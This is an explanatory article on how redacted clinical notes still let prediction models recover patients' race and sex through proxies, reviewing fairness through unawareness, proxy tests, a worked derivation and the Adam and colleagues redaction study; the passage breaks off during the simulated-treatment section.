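# How clinical notes carry bias into prediction models that are not given race or sex

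## Clinical notes, prediction models and the case for leaving race and sex out

A clinical prediction model estimates how likely a patient is to have a given outcome, such as death in the hospital or readmission within 30 days of discharge. Some models use only numbers and codes, while others use clinicians' notes. Developers often withhold race and sex from both kinds, hoping this will make the models treat all groups alike. For models that use notes, that hope depends on assumptions about what clinicians write and how hospitals record patients' outcomes.

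*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive models inside their record systems in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. About nine in ten of those hospitals used them to predict the course of inpatients' health or their risks, and somewhat under half used them to recommend treatments. These figures cover all predictive models, not only those that read free text. Of the hospitals using predictive models, about 74% had checked at least a few of them for bias, and 57% had checked all or most.

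### What a record and a note contain

A health record is the file, now usually electronic, that a hospital or practice keeps on each patient. Some of the record is in structured fields, each holding one kind of entry, such as a blood sodium level, a drug order, a billing code or an age. The rest is free text. A clinical note is free text that a clinician, or software acting for one, writes about a patient in the health record.

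Much research on clinical text uses MIMIC-IV, a public database that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston built from the hospital's files. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes 431,231 hospital stays by 180,733 patients between 2008 and 2019. The current release has about 546,000 stays, according to *M3*, a paper on software for querying the database. An earlier version, MIMIC-III, covers more than 40,000 patients. The patients in both versions were all treated at one hospital, so a finding from MIMIC may not hold elsewhere.

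The notes in MIMIC-IV are radiology reports and discharge summaries. A discharge summary covers the complaint that brought the patient in, the history of the illness, past conditions, physical examinations, the course of the stay and the final diagnoses. Before releasing the notes, the MIMIC team replaced names, places and other identifying details with underscores. It also removed two sections, Social History and Discharge Instructions, because they made it easier to work out who a patient was. This de-identification is meant to protect patients' identities, not to hide their race or sex. The database still has a field for "administrative gender" and records race in broad groups.

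Physicians, residents, nurse practitioners and physician assistants write notes for several purposes. *Clinical Notes*, a page of technical guidance for people who build record systems, lists handing a patient over to other clinicians, planning care, reporting on quality and billing. Billing is a major purpose. Professional coders read the signed notes and assign diagnosis codes for the bill, so much of the structured record begins as free text. In *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, a study based on observation and interviews, one attending surgeon said, "A good note is one that meets billing requirements; no more, no less!" The study also found that clinicians copy text forward from earlier notes to save time, and that this leads to errors.

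Patients read the notes too, and this affects how clinicians write them. In 2024, 95% of US hospitals let patients read their notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain*. *For Whom the Note Scrolls*, a history of the medical record, cites a Swedish survey in which sizable groups of oncologists admitted changing how they write about obesity, addiction and mental health.

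Clinicians increasingly use ambient documentation tools, which draft a clinical note from the audio of a visit for the clinician to review. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) counted 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals that use Epic, the country's largest record system, as adopters in June 2025, including hospitals whose parent system was still installing a tool. Stanford's tool fills in the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan, according to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, cautions that such a draft is not a direct record of the visit, because the software first transcribes the audio and then reshapes the transcript into a note.

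### From a note to a decision

*Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes NYUTron, a model built at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, and used to predict readmission within 30 days. When a physician signs a discharge summary, the record system sends the text to a server. A program there splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,000, and keeps at most 512 of them. Notes in the trial averaged nearly 1,200 words, so the model received less than half of a typical note.

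NYUTron uses those tokens to predict the probability, from 0 to 1, that the patient will be readmitted within 30 days. A score of 0.07 or more counts as a prediction of readmission. Most patients are not readmitted, and the researchers chose this low threshold to catch at least 80% of those who are. The server stores the result and emails the physician who signed the note. People then decide how to respond. Jiang and colleagues suggest follow-up calls for patients at low risk and more caution about early discharge for those at high risk.

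The researchers trained the model in two stages. They first hid 15% of the tokens in 7.25 million notes and trained the model to fill the gaps, which taught it the language of the hospital. They then trained it on discharge notes paired with each patient's recorded outcome. Older models use features, which are measurements that people select in advance. A standard readmission rule called LACE uses four: length of stay, whether the patient came in as an emergency, the burden of other illnesses, and recent emergency visits. Nobody selects features for a model like NYUTron, and any word within the first 512 tokens can affect the score.

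A hospital can also use a general large language model (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of text to read and write language. It can give the LLM a note and ask how urgent the case is or which test should come next, without doing any training of its own. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* reports that Singapore General Hospital used OpenAI's GPT-4o without further training to draft notes from recorded consultations. NYUTron is also a language model, but it is small, returns only a score, and was trained on one hospital system's past notes and recorded outcomes. A general LLM is trained on text of all kinds rather than to predict a hospital's recorded outcomes, and its answer depends heavily on how the user words the request.

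### Labels and three ways to measure error

The label is the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict. NYUTron's label was "readmitted" if NYU's record contained a new admission note within 30 days of discharge. The table shows eight invented patients and a model that raises an alert at a score of 0.5 or above.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Alert? | Label: readmitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
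| A | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| C | 0.7 | yes | no |
| D | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| E | 0.4 | no | no |
| F | 0.3 | no | yes |
| G | 0.2 | no | no |
| H | 0.1 | no | no |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Four patients here came back and four did not, which makes 16 pairs with one of each. In 13 of them the patient who came back has the higher score, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

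Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and the observed rate of the outcome. Patients A to D have an average predicted risk of 75%, and three of the four came back. Patients E to H average 25%, and one of the four came back. The model is therefore well calibrated in both bands. Halving every score would not change the AUC, because the patients would stay in the same order. But calibration would be poor, because the average predicted risk would be 37.5% for a group in which 75% return.

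The false negative rate is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model fails to flag. The model missed one of the four patients who returned, Patient F, so the rate is 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would flag F but also cause a false alarm for E. A hospital can calculate each of these measures separately for women and men, or for Black and white patients, and a model with good overall figures can still do poorly in one group.

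NYUTron's trial ran from January to April 2022 and covered 29,286 discharges, of which 3,271 led to a readmission. The AUC was 0.787. The model flagged 2,692 of the readmissions and missed just under 18%. Only about one alert in five was correct, which implies that the model flagged around 13,000 discharges, or nearly 45% of the total. Its performance also varied between departments and between patients of different demographics, and Jiang and colleagues left the causes to later work. The trial did not test whether patients fared better when the model was used.

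### Race in the record and in medical formulas

Race in a health record is a social category, reported by the patient or entered by staff. *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, a brief from the US health policy organization KFF, calls race a socio-political system of categorization and notes that the usual categories correlate poorly with genetic ancestry. Living conditions and medical treatment differ between the categories, so race can predict health without being a biological trait. Sex in these studies is also taken from the record. Both are sensitive attributes, meaning characteristics on which care should not depend without a medical reason. For sex, there is often a clear medical reason, such as pregnancy.

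Medicine has long put race into its formulas deliberately, and that history is probably the strongest reason people want race removed. Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, trace the practice to the spirometer, a nineteenth-century instrument for measuring lung capacity. Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician, used it to compare enslaved Black Americans with free white Americans. He found that the enslaved group's capacity was about 20% lower and took this as proof that Black people were suited to slavery. A 1974 study of asbestos workers reported a 13% difference, and manufacturers later built a modified version of that figure into spirometers around the world. A Black patient's reading then had to be worse than a white patient's to count as abnormal.

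*Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) describes a lawsuit over asbestos damage. In the 1990s, the manufacturer Owens Corning argued that Black workers in Baltimore could not join the suit because their lungs did not meet the race-specific criteria for impairment. A Maryland judge eventually rejected the argument.

Clinicians use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. The standard equations raised the estimate by about 16% for Black patients on the theory that they had more muscle. Suppose a clinic refers patients for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20. A Black patient with an unadjusted value of 18 would come out at about 21 and have to wait. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the adjustment, which was triggered by a checkbox, delayed Black patients' access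 to transplants for years. When Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, dropped the adjustment, it reclassified one in three of its Black patients, according to *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism*. A calculator for the chances of vaginal birth after a caesarean also adjusted its results for Black and Hispanic women. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have since moved away from such tools.

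### The argument for an attribute-blind model

In each of these formulas, somebody had chosen to include race as an input, and removing it removed the adjustment. Applying the same remedy to a prediction model produces an attribute-blind model, which receives no field or word stating the sensitive attribute. Computer scientists call this idea fairness through unawareness. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) formally defines a model as a function *f* that turns a set of inputs *X* into a prediction, and the rule is met if *X* does not include the protected attribute. Two patients with identical inputs must therefore get identical scores, whatever their race or sex.

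The rule is attractive partly because anyone can check it by looking at the list of inputs. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) explains that people often credit the rule with avoiding what US law calls disparate treatment, meaning decisions based explicitly on a protected attribute. Like most work that defines the rule, it describes the rule as insufficient in most applications. The rule also matches a common moral intuition. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017) quotes the developers of a model for criminal sentencing, who left race out because "we do not want to punish people longer because of their race."

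Some clinical evidence also supports leaving out race and sex. *Fairness-Aware Interpretable Modeling (FAIM) for Trustworthy Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2024) generated many models of nearly equal accuracy from emergency department data and ranked them by how fairly they treated groups defined by race and sex. In one of its two datasets, the five best models all left out race, and none of the worst hundred did. In the other, drawn from MIMIC-IV, the top model left out both race and sex. However, these were regression models built on selected variables and did not use clinical notes.

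With notes, leaving out a field is not enough, because the text itself may state that the patient is a Black woman. NYUTron, for instance, was not attribute-blind in the full sense: Jiang and colleagues describe no step that took such words out. The extra step is redaction, which means deleting from a note the words that state a sensitive attribute. Developers rarely spell out the whole case for a redacted, attribute-blind model, but it needs four premises:

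1. A model cannot treat groups differently on the basis of information it lacks.
2. Deleting the fields and words that state race or sex removes that information.
3. What remains in the note describes the patient and not the writer's attitude to the patient.
4. The recorded outcome means the same thing in every group.

The first premise seems to follow directly from the formal definition. The second has practical support, because hospitals already delete sensitive text on a large scale. The MIMIC team ran two detection programs over its notes, removed whatever either program flagged, and had people check the results. The words for race and sex would fit on a fairly short list, so they should be easier to find than names and addresses, which vary far more.

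The purpose of clinical notes supports the third premise. Trained professionals sign them, colleagues rely on them to treat the patient, and much of the text covers examinations, test results and drugs. A clinician who let personal feelings into a note would also be showing them to other staff and, these days, to the patient.

The fourth premise is easiest to accept for outcomes such as death or readmission, which seem to leave little room for opinion. NYU applied the same rules to every patient. A discharge status of "expired" counted as a death in the hospital, and a new admission note within 30 days counted as a readmission. Neither rule referred to the patient's race or sex.

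## How an attribute that was left out returns through a proxy

A patient's race and sex are correlated with much of what goes into a note, including the patient's illnesses, relatives, religion, language and how they reached the hospital. A model that is never given race or sex can therefore recover part of that information from these other details. The first two premises do not account for this, because they treat race or sex as a single entry that developers can delete.

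Such details are proxies. A proxy is information correlated with an attribute the model did not receive, which lets the model act on that attribute anyway. The standard example is lending. Many American neighborhoods are racially segregated, so a bank that leaves out race but uses the zip code can still turn away a disproportionate share of Black applicants.

Scholars disagree about how much more than correlation with an attribute is needed to call something a proxy for it. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, argues that the term has no fixed definition and that choosing one is a political decision, which programmers now often make by intuition. For clinical notes, a usable definition must at least separate proxies from ordinary medical facts.

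### Proxies and medical predictors

Correlation with race is a very weak test of whether a variable is a proxy for it, because many facts about a person are at least weakly correlated with race. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle hemoglobin allele, the gene variant behind sickle cell disease. The result is correlated with race, but it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race when it is used to predict sickle cell anemia, since the allele has far more to do with the disease than race does.

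The same problem comes up in real notes. *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studied nursing notes from two hospitals. In both, "sickle" was among the ten words that most strongly predicted that a patient was Black. Sickle cell disease causes attacks of severe pain that often bring people back to the hospital, so a readmission model that raises its score when the word appears is using a medical fact, even though the word also predicts race.

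The same word could be a proxy when a model predicts a different outcome. Suppose the doctors at some hospital had long given Black patients less pain relief for broken bones, and developers trained a model on those decisions. Sickle cell disease is no reason to withhold painkillers, but the model might recommend less pain relief when a note contains "sickle", because patients whose notes contain that word are probably Black.

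Whether a word is an objectionable proxy also depends on the kind of decision being made. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) discusses the *Dekker* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice found pregnancy so tightly linked to sex that a decision based on it was sex discrimination. But a model that predicts complications in childbirth has to use pregnancy, so no list of proxy words holds for every model.

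### Does the feature keep its weight once the attribute is known?

In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, the law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) define proxy discrimination more strictly, as a neutral-looking practice that is useful at least partly *because* it affects a protected group differently.

They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to testing for BRCA variants, which are strongly linked to some cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are relatively likely to come from families with those cancers. If the insurer added each applicant's genetic risk to the model, membership would probably stop predicting claims. If it added race instead, membership would probably predict claims as well as it did before. Membership is therefore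 a proxy for genetic risk and not for race, even if the higher prices fall mainly on African Americans.

Developers can test whether a feature is a proxy for the attribute by training the model once without the attribute and once with it, then comparing the feature's weight in the two versions. If the weight falls to zero when the attribute is added, the feature was only standing in for it. If the weight falls partway, some of it came from the attribute. If it stays the same, the feature predicts the outcome for other reasons.

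In 2007 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ran this test on the credit-based scores that car insurers use to predict claims. The insurers' models did not include race, but Black and Hispanic customers had much lower scores on average. For bodily injury claims, customers in the lowest tenth of scores posed 2.20 times the risk of those in the highest tenth. When the FTC added race, ethnicity and neighborhood income to the model, the ratio fell to 2.10. Scores also predicted claims within each racial group. So the scores mostly predicted claims in their own right, and acted as a proxy to a small degree.

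Proxy effects are sometimes larger. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie used data from New York City to examine algorithms of the kind that courts use to decide whom to detain before trial. Nearly all the common algorithms had substantial proxy effects that disadvantaged Black defendants.

The test requires data on the omitted attribute. The FTC got customers' race from the Social Security Administration, but a hospital that has deleted race from all its data cannot run the test. The result can also depend on the type of model. Tschantz considers two features that carry exactly the same information. Ridge regression, a common method that discourages large weights, gives each a weight of 0.5, although either one alone would get a weight of 1. Whichever feature an auditor starts with will then look like a proxy for the other. A language model has no single weight for a word,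 so the auditor has to change the word and measure how much the output changes.

### Mixed cases

Many details in a clinical note give medical information but also act as proxies for other attributes. Arrival by ambulance is a sign of an emergency, but it also depends on whether the patient owns a car or knows someone who can drive.

The use of an interpreter suggests that a patient speaks little English, which is often a clue to ethnicity. It may also matter medically, because a history taken through an interpreter could be less complete, and a patient who misunderstood the discharge instructions could be more likely to come back. The strength of the clue depends on what else is known. Tschantz points out that the language a family speaks at home is much more strongly associated with being an immigrant when the country they live in is also known. Training a model at a single hospital builds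 in that kind of context.

A mention of a husband usually indicates that the patient is a woman, and it also correlates with race. Adam and colleagues found that, among married women in the MIMIC notes, the word "husband" appeared in the notes of 64% of white patients and 50% of Black patients. But a husband may also help with medicines and meals at home, which could lower the risk of readmission. Adding sex and race to the model would probably reduce the word's weight, but not to zero.

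These cases are a problem for Prince and Schwarcz's definition. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, gives the example of zip code. Even in a model that includes race, zip code would keep much of its power to predict whether a borrower repays, because it is also correlated with wealth and income. Under a strict reading of the definition, zip code is then not a proxy for race, although it plausibly feels like one.

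Hellman considers two other accounts and finds that neither covers every case. One is that a feature is a proxy if past injustice explains its correlation with the attribute. That fits the zip code but not the Facebook group, since people with a genetic risk would seek each other out even in a society that had never mistreated them. The other account, which Hellman finds in US constitutional law, requires someone to intend the feature as a way to select by race or sex. Under that rule, a redacted clinical model would almost never contain a proxy, because its developers were trying to avoid selecting by either.

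In Hellman's view, calling a feature a proxy means that using it should be treated like using the attribute itself. Whether it should be depends on what makes discrimination wrong, which statistics cannot settle. The test is still useful to a hospital because it measures how much of a feature's weight comes from the attribute. Clinicians then have to judge whether the remaining weight reflects a good enough medical reason to use the feature.

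### How much of an old gap comes back

Proxies can carry past inequality into a model that never receives the attribute. In a simple case, we can use elementary probability to calculate how much. The derivation below does not come from a published source.

Suppose a hospital has treated patients in group B at a rate *p* and patients in group A at a higher rate, *p* + *d*. Nothing else affected who got the treatment. Developers train a model on these past decisions, giving it the notes but not the group. For any particular note, let *q* be the chance that a patient with that note belongs to group A. The best prediction the model can make is

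score = *p* + *d* × *q*

because everyone with that note had at least the rate *p*, and the share *q* who belong to group A had an extra *d*. The model does not have to calculate *q* or represent the groups in any way. It only has to match the past treatment rate among patients with similar notes, and that rate already depends on *q*.

Average scores in the two groups therefore differ by *d* times the difference in their average *q*. That difference turns out to equal R², the share of the attribute's variance that the text explains. R² is 0 if the two groups' notes are indistinguishable, and 1 if every note gives the group away. So:

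gap in average scores = *d* × R²

To see why, let π be group A's share of all patients and E an average over all patients. Among patients with a given *q*, a fraction *q* belong to group A. The average *q* is therefore E[*q*²]/π in group A and (π − E[*q*²])/(1 − π) in group B. Subtracting the second from the first gives

(E[*q*²] − π²) / (π(1 − π))

The top line is the variance of *q*, and the bottom line is the variance of group membership. Their ratio is R².

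Suppose a hospital treated 80% of the 1,000 patients in group A and 50% of the 1,000 in group B. A word that is medically irrelevant to the treatment appears in 60% of group A's notes and 30% of group B's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Treated in the past | 800 | 500 |
| Notes with the word | 600 | 300 |
| Average score from the blind model | 0.664 | 0.636 |
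| Patients with a score above 0.65 | 600 | 300 |

The word appears in the notes of 900 patients. The hospital treated 630 of them (480 from group A and 150 from group B), so the model gives all 900 a score of 0.70. Of the 1,100 patients without the word, the hospital treated 670 (320 from group A and 350 from group B), so the model gives them a score of about 0.61.

The two groups' average scores then differ by 2.7 percentage points. The formula gives the same answer, because the word explains 1/11 of the variance in group membership and 30 × 1/11 is 2.7. If the developers added the group to the model, every patient in group A would score 0.80 and every patient in group B would score 0.50, whether or not their notes contained the word. The word would lose all its weight, so by the test above it is purely a proxy.

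Hospitals often act on a cutoff, which can turn the 2.7-point gap back into the full 30-point gap. If a hospital treats everyone with a score above 0.65, it treats exactly the patients whose notes contain the word, who make up 60% of group A and 30% of group B. The model still satisfies the formal rule of fairness through unawareness.

The new gap matches the old one only because of the numbers chosen here. It would disappear with a cutoff of 0.60, because the hospital would treat everybody, or with 0.75, because it would treat nobody. But if the word appeared in 90% of group A's notes and 10% of group B's, the scores would be 0.77 and 0.53, and a cutoff of 0.65 would produce an 80-percentage-point gap in treatment, far larger than the one the doctors had created. Real notes contain many words and produce a wide spread of scores, so the jump would usually be less abrupt. Even so, an audit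 that compares only average scores could miss most of the difference in care.

Adam and colleagues found that notes on Black and white married women use the word "husband" at different rates. In a sample with equal numbers of each group, that word would explain only 2% of the variance in race. But a note may contain hundreds of such weak clues, and together they can explain much more. Adam and colleagues also ran a simulation with real redacted notes and an artificial treatment gap. A model that was not given race reproduced about a third of the gap in its recommendations, whether the gap was 10 points or 30.

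Deleting one clue lowers R² only if the remaining text doesn't carry all of the same information. Prince and Schwarcz argue more generally that when obvious proxies are removed, a model trained on enough data will find less obvious ones. A model that is better at processing text may also make the problem worse, because the more of the attribute's variance it can extract from the notes, the more of the old gap it reproduces.

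The derivation assumes that only the group affected treatment. If sicker patients were also more likely to get the treatment, and the notes record how sick they were, scores will differ between the groups for medical reasons too. The formula also does not show whether the original gap was unfair, because the arithmetic would be the same if *d* were a true difference in how often two groups fall ill. Weerts and colleagues make the general point that when an outcome is associated with a protected characteristic, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the association.

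### Revealing, using and harming

People who worry about proxies often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that the text reveals the attribute, that the model uses this information, and that this use harms patients.

Researchers can show that notes reveal race by training a second model to guess race from them. Success proves only that the notes contain this information, which Weerts and colleagues call proxy capacity and distinguish from proxy use. In their example, an algorithm could probably predict skin color from photographs of faces, but a face recognition system built on those photographs does not necessarily use that information against a racial group. Adam and colleagues likewise say that a model's ability to predict race from notes is not harmful in itself.

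To show that a clinical prediction model uses a proxy, an auditor has to test that model itself. The auditor can change the proxy, hold everything else fixed and see whether the output changes. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) includes this causal condition when it defines proxy discrimination as the presence of a correlate of the protected class that also has a causal influence on the output.

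A model can use a proxy without being able to identify the attribute behind it. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) gave language models ordinary chat histories, followed by questions on subjects such as salaries and medical symptoms. The models were poor at guessing the users' characteristics. Kimi K2.6, the strongest model in the study, did better than always guessing the largest group on only two of the seven characteristics tested.

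Even so, the topic of the earlier chat affected the advice. Users who had discussed pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor. People living in Europe and the Americas discussed pets more often, so they got that advice somewhat more often than people elsewhere with the same symptoms. The differences between demographic groups were small, at most two answers in 50, and the chats were not clinical notes. But the study shows that a developer cannot rule out proxy use just because a model fails to guess a patient's race when asked.

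Harm is harder to establish, because a model can use a feature without producing a difference between groups. Tschantz describes a model that adds two features together in a population where one is always the negative of the other. Changing either feature alone changes the output, but across the population their effects cancel out.

When scores differ between groups, the effect on patients depends on how the hospital uses the scores. If a high readmission score prompts a follow-up call, a group whose scores are too low gets fewer calls than it needs. If doctors withhold an operation because the predicted risk of death is high, patients whose scores are too high may miss operations that would have helped them. The effect also depends on whether the difference in scores matches a difference in need, which is hard to check where label bias has distorted the recorded outcome.

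### The ambulance case

Ambulance use shows how some of the three claims can be true when others are not. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 details that should not by themselves decide how urgently a patient needs care. They included insurance, housing, need for an interpreter and means of arrival. This was a small, single-author test of one model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, which is now well out of date.

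Zhang had the model rate 220 emergency visits from a public sample of MIMIC-IV on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. The model rated each visit without the extra detail and then with each of two opposite versions of it. For about three quarters of the details, the average ratings differed significantly between the two versions. The model rated visits as more urgent when the added detail was arrival by ambulance.

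In the hospital's records, white patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients at the same level of urgency. Zhang concluded from the two findings that the model may rate white patients as more urgent than others with the same clinical presentation.

The first claim holds in a weak form, since the means of arrival is correlated with race but predicts any one patient's race poorly. The second has some support, since changing the sentence changed the rating. But the sentence about the ambulance also said that the patient had been delayed in getting transport, and the alternative said that the patient had come by private car after recognizing the symptoms promptly. The model may have been reacting to the delay. The prompt also stated each patient's race and gender, so the model already had the information that the ambulance might otherwise have supplied.

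Zhang inferred, rather than measured, the racial gap in ratings. Some invented figures illustrate how large it might be. Suppose the model moves 30% of patients who arrive by ambulance up one level because of how they arrived, and that at equal urgency 50% of white patients and 40% of Black patients come by ambulance. The model would then move up 15% of white patients and 12% of Black patients, a difference of three in every hundred. Those three additional white patients would probably see a doctor sooner, and in a crowded department somebody else would wait longer. A hospital would have to compare waiting times and outcomes for equally ill Black and white patients to find out whether this happens.

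## What redacted notes still reveal about a patient

Arrival by ambulance is one weak clue to a patient's race. Adam and colleagues measured how much redacted notes reveal about race when a model combines all such clues. Their study is the main evidence against the second premise, that deleting the words for race removes the information about it.

### Two hospitals and a short list of deleted words

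The researchers used nurses' notes from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, taken from MIMIC-III, and from Columbia University Medical Center in New York. The Boston data had 668,768 notes on 28,032 patients, about 24 per patient. The New York data had 3.55 million notes on 29,807 patients, about 119 per patient. Almost all the patients were adults or newborns in intensive care, and the study used only their first stay. All the patients had reported their race as Black or white. About 10% of the Boston patients and 20% of the New York patients were Black.

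To decide what to delete, the researchers trained a simple model to predict race from the unredacted notes, then searched its most predictive words for any that named a race. They found six: African-American, African, Black, Creole, Caucasian and White. A program deleted these wherever they appeared, with or without capitals, so it would also have removed "white" from "white blood cell".

The New York notes still contained place names, some of which indicated a patient's likely race. So the researchers also deleted eight area codes and 13 words for places and hospitals, including Brooklyn, Harlem and Jamaica.

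### How well the models recovered race

Adam and colleagues trained four models to predict race from the redacted notes. Three received all the notes from a patient's stay as a bag of words, which records the words in a text but not their order. One of these was a logistic regression, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. Another, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees. The third merged the predictions of those two. The fourth model, SciBERT, is a language model trained on scientific papers, and it processed one note at a time. If it predicted "Black" for any of a patient's notes, the researchers used that as its prediction for the patient. They could not run SciBERT on the New York data, which had to stay on a server without the necessary hardware.

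The researchers trained each model on 70% of the patients and tested it on the rest, using ten random splits. The merged model did best, with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Its AUC stayed above 0.7 in every subgroup tested, including patients with diabetes, those with obesity and those in each type of intensive care unit. For newborns, it was 0.81 in Boston and 0.71 in New York. Newborns have no job, religion or history of arguments with staff, so the clues in their notes must come from the baby's body, the parents or the care.

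An AUC of 0.83 leaves a lot of doubt about any one patient. Suppose the model's scores for Black and white patients form two bell curves of equal width. A cutoff that correctly labels 75% of the Black patients as Black would also mislabel about 25% of the white patients. Nine in ten of the Boston patients were white, so about three quarters of the people the model labeled Black would be white. But as the previous section showed, a treatment model can reproduce an old gap in treatment without identifying anyone's race correctly.

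The researchers then deleted more words from the Boston notes. Removing the common words about skin lowered the AUC from 0.83 to 0.76, and removing the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered it to 0.73. So a few dozen words accounted for a good part of the signal, but the rest was spread through the text.

### What the telling words reflect

The table shows some of the words that pointed to each group, with the study's categories slightly rearranged. "Loving and caring" comes from a test of SciBERT, and the rest come from the bag-of-words analysis.

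| Kind of word | Pointed to a Black patient | Pointed to a white patient |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | sickle, hypertension, asthma, obese | hypothyroidism, anxiety |
| Skin | Mongolian | reddened, ecchymotic (bruised), pale, rash |
| Family and religion | Baptist, Bible, family members | husband, spouse, kosher, Hebrew, Russian |
| Care events | ER, stick | OSH (outside hospital) |
| Tone | difficult, demanding | loving and caring |

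The illness words mostly reflect disease, since sickle cell anemia, asthma and diabetes are more common among Black patients. But a diagnosis appears in a note only if a clinician makes it. Anxiety came up much more often in white patients' notes, and Adam and colleagues cite research suggesting that clinicians underdiagnose anxiety disorders in Black people. The gap may therefore reflect differences in diagnosis as much as differences in how common anxiety is.

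The skin words raise the strongest suspicion of missed care. "Mongolian" is probably harmless, since it describes a bluish birthmark common in babies with darker skin, and a fifth of the Boston patients were newborns. The words for redness, paleness and bruising are more concerning because nurses should look for these signs in everyone. Intensive care patients often cannot move, and reddened skin can be the first sign of a pressure injury. Dermatology textbooks contain few pictures of darker skin, so staff may not learn what to look for.

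It is also possible that nurses find these injuries in Black patients but describe them in other words. Word counts cannot show whether this happens, so a hospital would have to compare the notes with an independent skin examination or with the wounds that patients later developed. Adam and colleagues accept that their analysis does not show that nurses missed anything.

Religion, diet and language are social facts with little medical use in most prediction models. The words about family are harder to interpret. Among married women, the notes differed by race in their mentions of other relatives as well as husbands. "Father" appeared for 5% of white and 2% of Black patients, while "family members" appeared for 14% of white and 22% of Black patients. Different relatives may have visited, or nurses may have more readily treated white patients' visitors as individuals.

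Notes about a patient's care can reflect both illness and access to care. In New York, the word "ER" was a sign that the patient was Black, perhaps because people without a regular doctor are more likely to enter a hospital through the emergency room. In Boston, "difficult stick," which describes a patient whose veins are hard to reach with a needle, appeared in the notes of 2.4% of Black patients and 1.1% of white patients. Illness could explain the difference, since repeated needle sticks damage veins.

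Tone is the category closest to what people usually mean by bias, but the evidence here is thin. In Boston, "difficult" appeared in the notes of 27.9% of Black patients and 24.9% of white patients, often in phrases such as "difficult to assess" that do not judge the patient. "Demanding" is harder to read as neutral, and in New York it appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of white patients. These figures count any patient whose notes contain the word at least once, so a group with longer stays would have a higher percentage even if nurses wrote about everyone in the same way.

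The researchers took a note about a Black patient's family and added the words "Loving and caring, independent with cares" from a white patient's note. SciBERT's prediction of the patient's race changed from Black to white. They report that this happened in several instances, but not how often the prediction stayed the same.

### Could physicians tell?

Adam and colleagues also showed 42 physicians ten redacted notes from Boston, five about Black patients and five about white patients, and asked them whether each patient was Black or white and how sure they were. The physicians were right 54% of the time. They correctly identified 70% of the white patients but only 37% of the Black patients, and answered "white" about two thirds of the time. They described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses. When they said they had "some idea", they were right only 40% of the time.

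The researchers concluded that models can detect race in notes where human experts cannot. However, they chose the ten notes based on the model's earlier results: four it had classified correctly, four it had got wrong, and two on which it was undecided. The model would therefore score about five out of ten on these notes, and the physicians did at least as well.

The physicians also had less information than the models. They judged single notes, while the best models received everything the nurses had written during a stay. The models had trained on nearly 20,000 Boston patients whose race was given, but the physicians had no practice or feedback. A fairer test would use a random sample of patients, show the physicians the full set of notes and let them study some labeled examples first.

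The survey supports only the conclusion that a physician who reads one redacted note usually has no idea of the patient's race. Models may well be better than physicians at inferring race from redacted notes, as they seem to be with X-rays and other scans. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* found that models can predict race from such images, although experts are generally thought unable to.

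Adam and colleagues also argue that doctors could not supervise such a model, because they would not notice when the words behind a prediction were standing in for race. The survey did not test that. A doctor who saw "Baptist" or "sickle" at the top of a list would probably suspect race, but would have more trouble recognizing "another" as a sign of it, though that word was also among the ten that most strongly pointed to a Black patient in Boston.

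### The simulated treatment

To see what a treatment model might do with this information, the researchers paired real notes with invented conditions and treatments. They used the notes of all 2,014 Black adults in the Boston data and 2,014 white adults chosen at random. They assigned half of each group a condition, such as acute pain, that made them eligible for a treatment, but they gave the treatment to a larger share of the eligible white patients. In the version with the smallest gap, 80% of eligible white patients and 70% of eligible Black patients got it.

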